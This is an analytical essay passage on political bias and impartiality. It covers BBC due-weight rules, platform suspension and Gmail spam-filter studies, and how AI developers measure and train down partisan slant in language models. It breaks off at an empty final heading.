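In 2010 the BBC Trust, the BBC's governing body at the time, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to examine how well the BBC's science coverage followed these principles. The BBC Trust's *review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011) reports that he thought the coverage very good overall but its approach to impartiality at times "over-rigid". He criticised the attention the BBC had given to marginal opinion on the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, on genetically modified (GM) crops and on climate change. A team at Imperial College London separately analysed the content and found no significant factual inaccuracies. Both findings can be true, because a programme can report two people's opinions accurately and still give a false impression of the evidence.

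BBC managers replied that some scientific stories are also political, so it is sometimes justified to include a wider range of voices, including non-experts. They agreed to appoint a science editor and train staff. Three years later, Jones said the BBC was still making the same mistakes and accused its news department of "sticking two fingers up" at management (Ponsford, 2014, *‘BBC News sticking two fingers up to management’ says prof*).

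He had reason to be impatient. In 2018, as Terzian recounts, a local BBC station invited a Green Party campaigner to debate a climate-change denier on the question "Is climate change real?" The campaigner refused, and the station found a replacement. In 2022 the BBC's director of editorial policy said that even people who believe the Earth is flat should expect appropriate representation of their views. The BBC had a sensible written rule throughout, but individual producers and editors still had to apply it.

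### The Trump edit and the Prescott memo

The BBC's worst recent crisis began with an inaccuracy. In October 2024, shortly before the American presidential election, it broadcast the documentary "Trump: A Second Chance?" The filmmakers had joined two passages that Trump delivered more than 50 minutes apart in his speech of January 6, 2021, so that he seemed to be directly urging violence. They left out his call for supporters to protest "peacefully and patriotically".

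Michael Prescott, a former independent adviser to the BBC's editorial standards committee, criticised the edit in a memo to the BBC's board. The Daily Telegraph, a conservative newspaper, published the memo in November 2025. The BBC apologised for the edit. Its director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned.

The memo covered much more than the edit. Prescott also alleged slanted coverage of transgender issues and anti-Israel bias in the BBC's Arabic service, and he complained that managers had dismissed earlier warnings. The BBC's leaders denied that it was institutionally biased, and Prescott told a parliamentary committee that he did not think it was either. Some of the BBC's defenders called the affair a coup by its political enemies.

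Even if it was, the edit was still misleading, as anyone could confirm by comparing the documentary with the full speech. The wider charges need different evidence. Testing the one about transgender coverage would require a fair sample of stories and an agreed standard for judging them. The bad edit cannot prove that charge, but it did weaken the BBC's defence. The standards committee had discussed the edit months earlier, and the BBC's chairman, Samir Shah, later said it should have taken more formal action.

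In December 2025 Trump went further and sued the BBC in Florida for $10 billion, alleging defamation and unfair trade practices. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed the trade-practices claim but allowed the defamation claim to proceed, without ruling on its merits. Associated Press' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026) quotes Trump calling the ruling "A Huge Victory". Another judge has ordered him to testify under oath by December 11, though the court could extend that deadline. The BBC denies defaming him. Under American law, a public figure suing for defamation must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The BBC could therefore have misled its viewers without owing Trump anything.

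The BBC argued to Trump's lawyers, among other things, that the clip lasted only seconds in an hour-long film that also featured many of his supporters. That defends the film's balance but doesn't answer a complaint about accuracy. The film would have misrepresented his speech however many supporters it included. Likewise, a chatbot that invents a quotation from a senator cannot make up for it by listing arguments for and against her policies.

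A developer that receives a complaint like Prescott's should correct the misquotation as soon as it confirms the error, and investigate each wider charge separately.

### Three kinds of question

Whether a model should give one answer or several depends on the kind of question. Some questions have a settled factual answer, some depend on disputed evidence, and some depend on a choice between values that evidence can't settle.

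Suppose a user asks whether human activity is warming the planet. This is settled, so the fair answer is yes, with a brief explanation of how scientists know. The model can mention that a few scientists disagree, if it says how few. If the user asks for the sceptics' best arguments, the model should give them accurately and without sneering, and explain why most researchers reject them. A conservative who complains that the first answer lacks a second side is asking for false balance. So is an environmentalist who objects when a chatbot says that the GM foods now on sale are as safe to eat as other foods.

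A fact does not become uncertain because a powerful person disputes it. In September 2025 Trump warned pregnant women against taking paracetamol, which he linked to autism. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* criticises news reports that presented his warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid. A chatbot should report what he said, because it is news, and add that research has not shown that the drug causes autism.

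Economists dispute whether a higher minimum wage puts low-skilled workers out of work. Koehler's panel of economists split almost evenly on this, so if a user asks about it, an answer that reported only job losses, or only studies that found none, would be slanted. A fair answer describes both sets of findings and explains why they might differ, such as because of the size of the increase or the level of local wages. It should also be as specific as the evidence allows, because economists may agree about a very large increase while disagreeing about a small one. The answer has to change as research accumulates, and the panel's vote is more than ten years old.

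Two people can agree on every medical fact about abortion and still disagree about whether it should be legal, because they differ over the moral status of the fetus or how much that status should limit a woman's choices. On this question, fairness means balance. The model should present each position in terms its supporters would accept, with similar length and warmth, and should not say which is right. It should not divide the space according to opinion polls, since a majority can be wrong about morality. Doctors' opinions matter for the medical facts but can't settle the question either. The model should correct false factual claims from users on either side, such as that abortion is never medically necessary or that it never carries any risk.

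Many political questions involve both facts and values. Whether the government should raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs would be lost, and partly on how someone weighs those losses against higher pay for workers who keep their jobs. A good answer separates the factual question from the value judgement. Otherwise the model may present a value judgement as a finding, as Boykoff and Boykoff did with climate policy, or treat a finding as a matter of opinion.

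The state senator with the rent-control speeches asked for advocacy, so each speech can argue only one side, but the chatbot should help equally well with both. If it warns about homelessness in one speech, it should be as ready to mention an equally well-supported drawback in the other, or it should leave the warnings out of both.

### The written rules of OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies publish rules that resemble the BBC's. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Under the 2025 versions, a model should describe the significant views on a contested topic, put each in its strongest form, and give each attention in proportion to its support and evidence. On moral questions, it should generally explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. Fundamental violations of human rights are an exception, so a model asked whether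 slavery is wrong should say that it is.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on genuinely contested questions, use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. The constitution does not permit false balance, however. Reticence is mainly for questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people will dislike the answer. A business that builds on Claude can change some of these defaults, for instance to make a debate-practice app that argues one side.

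The two sets of rules would usually produce similar answers, but Anthropic's draw a clearer line between facts and values. OpenAI's phrase "support and evidence" is ambiguous, because a view can have wide public support but little evidence. If a model counted popularity as support, a successful campaign could get it to give a false claim more space. Proportional attention would also be the wrong rule for abortion if it meant giving the more popular side more space.

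Anthropic uses easy examples, the roundness of the Earth for clear evidence and the ethics of abortion for a conflict of values. Complaints are more likely to concern questions in between, such as the minimum wage, where a developer has to decide how divided the experts are. As at the BBC, a good written rule also doesn't guarantee that the model follows it.

### Who decides what is settled

An accuracy rule gives a lot of power to whoever decides which questions are settled. At an AI company this may be a small group of employees, and if they share the same politics they may overlook the same doubts. Jones himself wrote that "the expert is sometimes wrong". Facebook removed posts claiming that the COVID-19 virus was man-made and later admitted that it shouldn't have. The BBC Trust's *From Seesaw to Wagon Wheel* (2007) acknowledged that the small minority who doubted the human role in climate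 change included "intelligent and articulate" people. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users states a mistaken consensus as fact, it may delay the correction.

Defenders of due weight can reply that even when both sides get equal room, someone still has to choose which views count as the two sides. A broadcaster that gave airtime to every belief would have to include the belief that the Earth is flat. Equal room also affects how readers judge the evidence, as it did with Koehler's readers, and it can mislead them. At a BBC seminar quoted in the 2007 report, the head of television, Jana Bennett, argued that journalists have a duty to understand "where the weight of the evidence has got to".

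Due weight also does less damage than censorship when the experts turn out to be wrong. Facebook deleted the posts about the virus, so users could not consider the claim. A chatbot applying due weight in 2021 could have said that many virologists favoured a natural origin, that direct evidence was thin and that some scientists wanted a laboratory accident investigated. That answer would have needed little correction later.

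Developers can judge whether a question is settled without relying on their own opinions. It probably is if several independent kinds of evidence support the same answer and researchers in different countries and with different politics accept it. Critics should also have had a real chance to publish their objections and get a response. A single official body's position is not enough, because a government can change it. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, although many large studies had found no link. A chatbot that repeated the agency's position would have changed its answer when the website changed.

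These tests still require judgement, and careful people could disagree about borderline cases. The model can describe how strong the evidence is, what it rests on and what would change the conclusion, rather than treat every question as either settled or open. This gives readers a basis for disagreeing with the developer's classification. The developer can also record why it treated a question as settled and when it last reviewed that decision.

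A record of this kind would make complaints easier to judge. Someone who says a chatbot presented an unresolved dispute as settled could point to studies the developer overlooked, and the developer could read them.

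## Whether unequal results show unequal treatment

Many complaints of bias concern a total rather than a single answer, such as a complaint that a platform has suspended more conservatives than liberals, or that a chatbot has criticised one president more often than another. The total may be accurate, but it depends on how the people on each side behaved as well as on how the company treated them.

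### One rule and two groups

Suppose a platform suspends anyone who posts a false election date. It has 1,000 users who support the Orange party and 1,000 who support the Purple party, and in one month 100 Orange supporters and 25 Purple supporters break the rule. The base rates, meaning how often the behaviour the rule targets occurs in each group before anyone applies the rule, are 10% and 2.5%. The platform catches 80% of violators in each group, so it suspends 80 Orange supporters and 20 Purple supporters. The Orange party can truthfully say that its supporters are suspended four times as often, but people who posted a false date faced the same risk of suspension whichever party they supported.

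Now suppose the platform's reviewers are lenient toward the Purple party and catch only 40% of its violators. The platform then suspends 80 of the other party's supporters and 10 of Purple's. Nobody could detect the leniency from these totals, because fair reviewers would have suspended nearly the same numbers in a month when only 12 or 13 Purple supporters broke the rule. Rechecking the suspensions wouldn't help either, since all 90 suspended users did post a false date. The evidence is in the accounts that the platform didn't suspend, which now include 15 Purple violators instead of five.

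| | Orange suspensions (of 100 violators) | Purple suspensions (of 25 violators) | Share of violators caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal treatment** | 80 | 20 | 80% and 80% |
| **Leniency towards Purple** | 80 | 10 | 80% and 40% |
| **Equal totals** | 20 | 20 | 20% and 80% |

In the last row, the platform has tried to end the complaints by suspending the same number of accounts from each party. A Purple violator is now four times as likely to lose an account as an Orange violator, even though the totals look fair.

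To tell these cases apart, the platform needs a random sample of all its users, including those it never suspended. Reviewers who can't see anyone's party would decide who in the sample broke the rule, and the platform would then compare the share of each party's violators that it had suspended. It should also compare how often it suspended people who had done nothing wrong, because an inaccurate filter can catch the same share of violators in both parties and still suspend far more innocent people in one of them.

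Even this comparison doesn't test whether the rule itself is fair. Perhaps Purple supporters rarely post false dates but often spread rumours about rigged voting machines, which the rule doesn't cover. The platform could then enforce its rule evenly and still be harder on the Orange party. Someone would have to ask why the platform banned one kind of falsehood and not the other.

### Suspensions on Twitter after the 2020 election

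Conservatives said that Twitter suspended them more often than liberals, and after the 2020 election it did so overall. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, followed 9,000 people who had posted about the election that October, half using #Trump2020 and half using #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

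The researchers had also recorded which news sites these users linked to in the month before the election. They had eight professional fact-checkers rate the trustworthiness of 60 sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). By those ratings, the Trump group shared four times as many links to low-quality sites, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024).

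Conservatives can reply that "misinformation" is a slanted category and that fact-checkers lean left. Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* explains how the study dealt with this objection. A panel of 970 ordinary Americans, balanced between Republicans and Democrats, rated the same sites, and the fourfold difference remained. When the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings, the Trump group still shared far more links to low-quality sites. The panel rated the New York Post and the Daily Mail relatively high and sites such as Before It's News near the bottom, so it wasn't simply marking down conservative outlets.

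That is a good answer to the charge that liberal raters created the difference, but it leaves other objections open. The panel could rate only the sites on the list, so links to misleading sites that weren't on it didn't count. Each rating also covers a whole site, even though poor sites can publish true stories and good newspapers can make mistakes. Linking to a poor site did not necessarily break Twitter's rules, and *Reason* points out that nobody knows for certain why Twitter suspended these accounts. The Trump accounts were also more likely to be bots, which could explain some of the suspensions.

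The study therefore shows that a neutral policy could have produced a large gap, but not that Twitter's policy was neutral. The university's press release says the analyses "do not rule out the possibility of any bias", but it also says the gap "should not be attributed to partisan bias", which goes further than the study's findings. A large gap was likely with or without bias, so it should barely change anyone's estimate of how likely it is that Twitter was fair.

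Mosleh and colleagues found the same association between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets, covering 2016 to 2023 and people from 16 countries. David Rand, one of the researchers, warns that politically active Twitter users don't represent conservatives in general, and says his argument would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation. The timing may also have mattered. In 2020, Trump's supporters could post about claims that the election was stolen, while in 2016, according to the magazine Reason, Democrats probably shared more of the dubious excuses for Hillary Clinton's defeat.

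A more direct test would compare posts that make the same false claim. If a platform labels one and ignores another, the reason can't be that one side spreads falsehoods more often. *An investigation of social media labeling decisions preceding the 2020 U.S. election* assembled suitable data on 1,035 posts that pushed 78 misleading claims about the election and had been reported to Facebook or Twitter. But outsiders rarely have such data, because they don't know which posts users report and the platforms' terms restrict automated collection.

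### Misleading posts on X

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used Community Notes instead of fact-checkers. Community Notes is a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users propose corrections to posts and other users rate them. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

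Between January 2023 and June 2024, users proposed 218,382 notes in English on posts by people whose party the researchers could infer. About 60% of these notes were on posts by Republicans, and the share rose to 70% among the notes that voters upheld. People tend to flag their opponents, but if the imbalance had come only from more Democrats writing notes, the Republican share should have fallen at this stage, because a note needs agreement across the political divide to succeed. Voters upheld 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts and 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts, and in total they found 2.3 times as many Republican posts misleading.

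Renault and colleagues also checked whether Republicans simply post more. In a random sample of 474,394 posts containing the word "the", they found that Democrats had written more than Republicans. The check is useful but incomplete, because it counts posts rather than readers, and a post that few people see is unlikely to attract a note. The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers assigned people to parties. Two other methods gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1.

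This study is less open to the objection about slanted definitions than the Twitter study, because X's users chose what to flag, on any subject, and judged the post itself instead of a website's reputation. But a note needs agreement from both sides, so the method can miss a falsehood that nearly everyone on one side believes. This could hide errors that are common in either party.

Mark Zuckerberg called Meta's fact-checkers politically biased when he replaced them with a similar system of notes. Renault and colleagues found that notes also flag Republicans more, and they argue that this undercuts his reasoning. Their finding shows only that he couldn't have proved the fact-checkers were biased by counting whom they flagged.

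### Gmail's spam filter

Republican campaigns have complained for years that Gmail hides their emails. Computer scientists at North Carolina State University studied spam filtering for *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022). They opened 102 new email accounts, signed them up to the mailing lists of candidates from both parties, and collected 318,108 emails between July and November 2020. In the accounts they left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of the Republicans' emails to spam and 8.2% of the Democrats'. Microsoft's Outlook filtered Democrats more, sending 95.8% of their emails to spam and 75.4% of the Republicans'. Yahoo also filtered Democrats more, by 14 percentage points.

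Because the two parties might write different emails, the researchers paired Republican and Democratic emails that were similar in features such as length, links and capital letters. They also paired emails by topic. In Gmail, the gap between the matched groups stayed above 40 points. The matched comparison is much better evidence than the raw count because it removes many differences in what the campaigns sent.

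The study by Iqbal and colleagues could not remove differences in the senders' histories. Google told Axios in *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) that the study did not adequately account for the filter's most important signal, which is what users have done with earlier messages. If thousands of people mark a campaign's emails as spam, Gmail may send them to spam even in a new account. Iqbal and colleagues concede that the filters may have learned from some voters' choices and applied them to others. After the researchers repeatedly moved everything in the spam folder to the inbox, Gmail sent only about 5% of Republican emails to spam. This shows that Gmail adapts to an individual user, but not whether other users' choices caused the original gap.

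An earlier test by The Markup (2020) suggests that party was not the only factor in how Gmail sorted political mail. Gmail put 63% of Pete Buttigieg's emails in the main inbox but sent more than 90% of those from two of his rivals for the Democratic nomination, Bernie Sanders and Amy Klobuchar, to the promotions tab. The test used a single account and covered sorting into tabs, not spam filtering.

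Republicans cited the North Carolina study as proof that Google was censoring them. Muhammad Shahzad, one of its authors, replied that it had found bias under certain circumstances but nothing to show "that someone is deliberately trying to turn the elections" (MediaPost, *Study Authors Deny GOP Claims of Gmail Bias Again*). Some of Google's defenders have also misdescribed the study. Krebs on Security (2025), a blog about computer crime, calls it "debunked" and its authors political consultants. They are computer scientists, and Google disputes the explanation for their counts but not the counts themselves.

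The Republican National Committee (RNC) complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law, that the filter amounted to an illegal contribution to Democrats. The commission voted 6–0 that it had no reason to believe this, according to the FEC's *MUR #7991*. Its lawyers wrote in the *First General Counsel’s Report* that Google "credibly asserts" that it runs the filter neutrally and for commercial reasons. The legal question was the filter's purpose. Techdirt's *As Expected, FEC Easily Tosses Out GOP’s Whiny Complaint* quotes the commission's reasoning that an unequal effect would not settle that question, even if the study had proved one.

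The RNC also sued Google in October 2022, and lost. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in January 2026 in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), mostly because the RNC was not a Gmail user and lacked the kind of relationship with Google that California law requires. The judges did not decide whether the filter was biased. When Republican committees asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate, a Google spokesman answered that the FEC and a federal court had already dismissed "these old claims", according to Campaigns & Elections' *GOP Campaign Committees Ask FTC to Investigate Gmail for Bias*. Both had dismissed them, but neither had tested whether Gmail treats similar senders alike.

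The FTC's chairman hasn't tested it either. In August 2025 Ferguson (2025), in *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, warned Google's parent company that it might be breaking consumer-protection law. His letter relies on a New York Post story, comments sent to the agency and the RNC's lawsuit. He adds that the known political preferences of the company's employees make the reports more credible. He also cites a video of executives upset by Trump's victory in 2016, which isn't evidence of how the filter works.

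The Post's story came from Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, which had run a better test than anything in the letter. According to Townhall, a conservative site, the firm sent emails that were identical except for the donation link. The email linking to WinRed, the main Republican fundraising platform, went to spam with a warning, while the one linking to ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent, reached the inbox. Since both emails had the same wording, the wording can't explain the difference.

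The reputation of the WinRed link might explain the difference. Krebs on Security asked companies that run spam traps, which are email addresses never signed up for anything, so they receive mail only from senders who guess, buy or harvest addresses. In the last week of July 2025, emails from WinRed hit one company's traps nearly four times as often as emails from ActBlue. These are raw counts, so the gap would mean less if WinRed's clients had sent four times as much email in total. Still, it gives Gmail a reason unrelated to party to distrust the link.

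Even so, the filter may have been unfair to some campaigns. Many candidates use WinRed, so a filter that treats every WinRed link as a sign of spam because some of them buy addresses will also count against those who don't. A test would compare campaigns from the two parties that never hit a spam trap and check whether their emails reach the inbox equally often.

In September 2025 Google stopped using a popular blocklist that, according to the Post, had been flagging emails improperly. Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports an estimate by the economists Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell that Republicans lost 142,126 first-time donations to the filtering during two periods of 2025. Their total of $117 million is more than $800 for each missing donation, which seems high for mass email appeals. The study also found that the summer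 losses occurred across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and three competing companies are more likely to have shared a source of data than a political plan. The Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations* accepts that the strongest defence of the filtering is that it was legitimate, and objects instead to the unaccountable power of a few companies over political messages, a complaint that proof of equal treatment would not answer.

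Google has now changed its rule for filtering campaign emails. In 2022 the FEC approved a Google trial that exempted campaigns from the spam filter. Doyle, in *Google Can Alter Spam Filter for Political Emails, FEC Decides*, quotes a Democratic commissioner who reluctantly voted for the trial because it would affect both parties equally. Google ended it in early 2023. Greenwood (2026), in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, explains that under a new programme that began in September 2026, any registered campaign can reach Gmail inboxes if it verifies its identity and users mark no more than 0.3% of its emails as spam over 14 days. The limit is the same for everyone, but if one party's recipients report more spam, more of that party's campaigns will fail it. Eric Wilson, who runs a Republican-aligned centre for campaign technology, welcomed the programme and said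 that Democrats had owed their advantage to better "email marketing infrastructure", which is an explanation based on what the parties did rather than on how Google treated them.

### When a model criticises one politician more

A count of a model's criticisms, like a count of suspensions, can't show unequal treatment by itself. Suppose users ask a chatbot about two governors, and it mentions 16 of the first governor's faults and four of the second's. If the first governor has 20 documented faults and the second has five, the model has mentioned 80% of each governor's faults. If it had mentioned only one of the second governor's faults, it would have favored that governor. If the developer responded to complaints by limiting the model to four criticisms of each governor, the model would mention 20% of the first governor's faults and 80% of the second's.

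The list of faults is hard to draw up. Platforms at least have written rules, but voters disagree about whether a tax rise was a failure or an achievement. A developer can limit the list to faults that evidence can settle, such as false statements, court judgments and findings by ethics committees. People from both parties should agree on the list before anyone looks at the model's answers, or they will be tempted to choose faults that make the model look fair or slanted.

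The number of accusations against a politician is a poor substitute for such a list. In the period Renault and colleagues studied, users of X proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, and only 13 succeeded. A model trained on text full of accusations might repeat them according to how often they appeared, and would then be hardest on the politicians whose opponents accused them most often. The developer therefore has to count the criticisms and also check whether each one is true.

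Some differences between the parties' records are real. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* found that 11.3% of the links Republican politicians posted from 2020 to 2022 led to untrustworthy sites, compared with 0.3% for Democrats, according to one of the two site-rating databases it used. A model can report this when asked without being slanted, but it would be slanted if it treated a particular Republican as dishonest because of the party's average, much as a filter can penalize a careful campaign for using WinRed.

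A developer can also test whether a model judges the same conduct differently depending on party. It can invent a governor who gave her brother a state contract, ask the model to assess her, and then ask again with only her party changed. If the model calls the Republican corrupt and says that the Democrat "faced questions", her conduct can't explain the difference. Invented cases won't reveal a model's factual errors about real people, so the developer should also compare real politicians from different parties whom an ethics committee found to have broken the same rule. A ranking of real presidents, like the one on antisemitism that Missouri's attorney general complained about, doesn't hold conduct constant, so the developer would have to check the reasons the model gave for each president's place.

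## Whether slant can be measured well enough to check a complaint

Changing only the governor's party and comparing the two answers is a small paired-prompt test. In these tests, the tester gives a model matching requests from two political sides and looks for differences in the answers. A person can judge one pair by reading it, but testing hundreds of subjects takes thousands of comparisons, so developers usually use a grader model, an AI model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, have each published a test that uses graders. They define bias differently, and a model can do well on one test and badly on another.

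### OpenAI's test of single answers

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics from party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five questions, worded from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question about immigration asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal one is worded as a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one as a claim that the country "is being invaded".

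The grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer separately. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view as illegitimate, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that, and refusing without a good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. At worst, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than its predecessors. Even the answers OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so a score of 0.1 means little unless it is compared with another model's.

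The overall score also doesn't show which side a model favors. A model that amplified only liberal anger could get the same score as one that amplified anger on both sides. OpenAI did compare the five wordings, and found that charged liberal questions made its models less objective than charged conservative ones did. It also found that the models rarely dismissed a user's view. Most likely, then, they agreed too warmly with angry liberals, which gives conservative complaints some support from OpenAI's own data.

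OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most of those responses presumably had nothing to do with politics, so the share among political responses would be higher. If one response in a hundred were political, it would be less than 1%. The test leaves out answers that rely on web search, so it can't be used to check a complaint about which news sources a chatbot uses.

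### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes a method that compares answers to paired prompts, using 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A pair might consist of a request for a persuasive essay in favour of the Democrats' approach to healthcare and a request for one in favour of the Republicans'. Other pairs are requests for stories, jokes or an assessment of the evidence.

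The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored answers mainly on even-handedness, which means that both requests get help of similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly, as would the chatbot in the state senator's complaint. The grader also recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the model refused.

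In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, which Anthropic treated as roughly level. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Claude's prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed, and Anthropic says system prompts can make a noticeable difference, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may partly reflect this difference in prompts.

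Newer Claude models score higher on even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user of one. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 22, 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. Anthropic adjusts the test from time to time, so the 2025 and 2026 figures are only roughly comparable.

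In October 2026 Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for all three of its 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That machine-run site tested two of the models on its own 36 pairs of mirrored prompts, and a judge model from another developer found them even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This is reassuring but can't confirm the 99%, since a model that treated only 95% of pairs evenly would still treat all 36 evenly about one time in six. In repeated trials the site found stronger signs of uneven answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from the one Claude pair it retested.

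A high average can also hide a small slant. A score of 98.3% is equivalent to about 23 failures in 1,350 pairs. Those failures are probably noise if they hurt conservatives and liberals about equally, but if all 23 gave conservatives the weaker answer, the model has a consistent tilt on some subjects. The percentage is the same either way, so a developer that publishes it should also say which side got the weaker answer in each failed pair.

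### Tone and helpfulness

A model can help both sides at similar length and still write about them differently. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, Center for AI Safety, May 2026) gives an example from GPT-5.5. The model responded to a request to criticise Christianity with a long list of harms, from the cover-up of abuse to political authoritarianism. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and attributed the harms to particular governments and extremist movements. Someone who saw only one of these answers might think it was reasonable.

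The Center's test uses 50 pairs of subjects that play similar roles on opposite sides, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or labour unions and the Chamber of Commerce. The Center asks the model how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, in five wordings, which makes 1,000 pairs of prompts. One judge compares the tone of the two answers, using a list of 38 ways to slant a text, such as hedging one side's facts while stating the other's flatly, or writing that one side "noted" something while the other "claimed" it. A second judge scores how helpful each answer is.

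Phan and colleagues keep the two scores separate because a model can raise either one at the expense of the other. A model that hedges everything has an even tone but is little use to anyone. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, scored 48.6% for tone, higher than any newer commercial model in the table below, but only 24.4% for helpfulness. A model that argues whatever the user wants with full conviction is helpful, but its tone may be slanted toward whichever side it is arguing.

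| Model (May 2026) | Average | Tone | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B after the Center's training | 78.3% | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.5% | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 57.0% | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.0% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.4% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
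| Qwen3-14B before training | 36.3% | 20.9% | 51.6% |

The Center calls the second score "Helpfulness Consistency", but the name is misleading because the score is an average over single answers and can't show on its own whether one side is getting worse service. A model that was fully helpful to liberals and useless to conservatives would score 50%, the same as a model that was half helpful to everyone. The tone judge would probably detect the first model's unequal treatment, because it is given both answers.

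The wording of a request greatly changes the scores. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.6% for helpfulness when the prompt began "Argue that", but 38.4% when it began "Tell me how" and ended "Don't hold back!" Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71.0% for tone on the "Argue that" prompts and 18.0% on the plain "Tell me how" ones. A critic and a company that used different wordings could honestly publish contradictory results.

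Scores also go out of date quickly, and newer models do not always score better. On the Center's test, OpenAI's average fell from 64.7% for GPT-5 to 43.0% for GPT-5.2, then rose to 57.2% for GPT-5.5. xAI's fell from 67.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 48.4% for Grok 4.3.

### Training a model towards the middle

The top model in the Center's table is a version of Qwen3-14B, a small Alibaba model, that Phan and colleagues trained to be more consistent. They post-trained it with reinforcement learning, using another AI model to judge its answers. They wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on subjects from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues.

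Half of the prompts asked how good or bad something on the left or right was, and for these the judge rewarded direct help and penalised refusals. The other half said "Tell me about" a topic. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two answers, one with a hidden left-wing spin and one with a hidden right-wing spin. The judge rated each new answer from 1 (like the left-wing version) to 5 (like the right-wing version). An answer at the midpoint earned 4 points, an answer one step away earned 2, and an answer at either end earned 1.

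To keep the model from giving vague answers, the researchers multiplied these points by 3 if the answer was helpful, by 1 if it was evasive and by 0 if it was broken. A balanced answer therefore earned 12 points if it was helpful and 4 if it was evasive, while a helpful answer at either extreme earned 3.

The training roughly tripled the model's score for tone and raised its helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. Gemini was the judge during training and GPT-5.5 did the final scoring, so the gains were not limited to the judge used in training. The model also improved from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test, whose prompts look quite different. These results are good evidence that a developer can reduce this kind of slant cheaply, at least in a small model.

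Adding an instruction to the system prompt worked less well. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the public prompt that Anthropic uses on its website, its tone score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average hardly changed. In Hall's survey, members of the public preferred the answers that models gave after a similar instruction, but those were answers to open questions. The Center's prompts ask for one side of the case, and a user who wants that has more reason to be annoyed by the other side's arguments.

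### When equal treatment is the wrong standard

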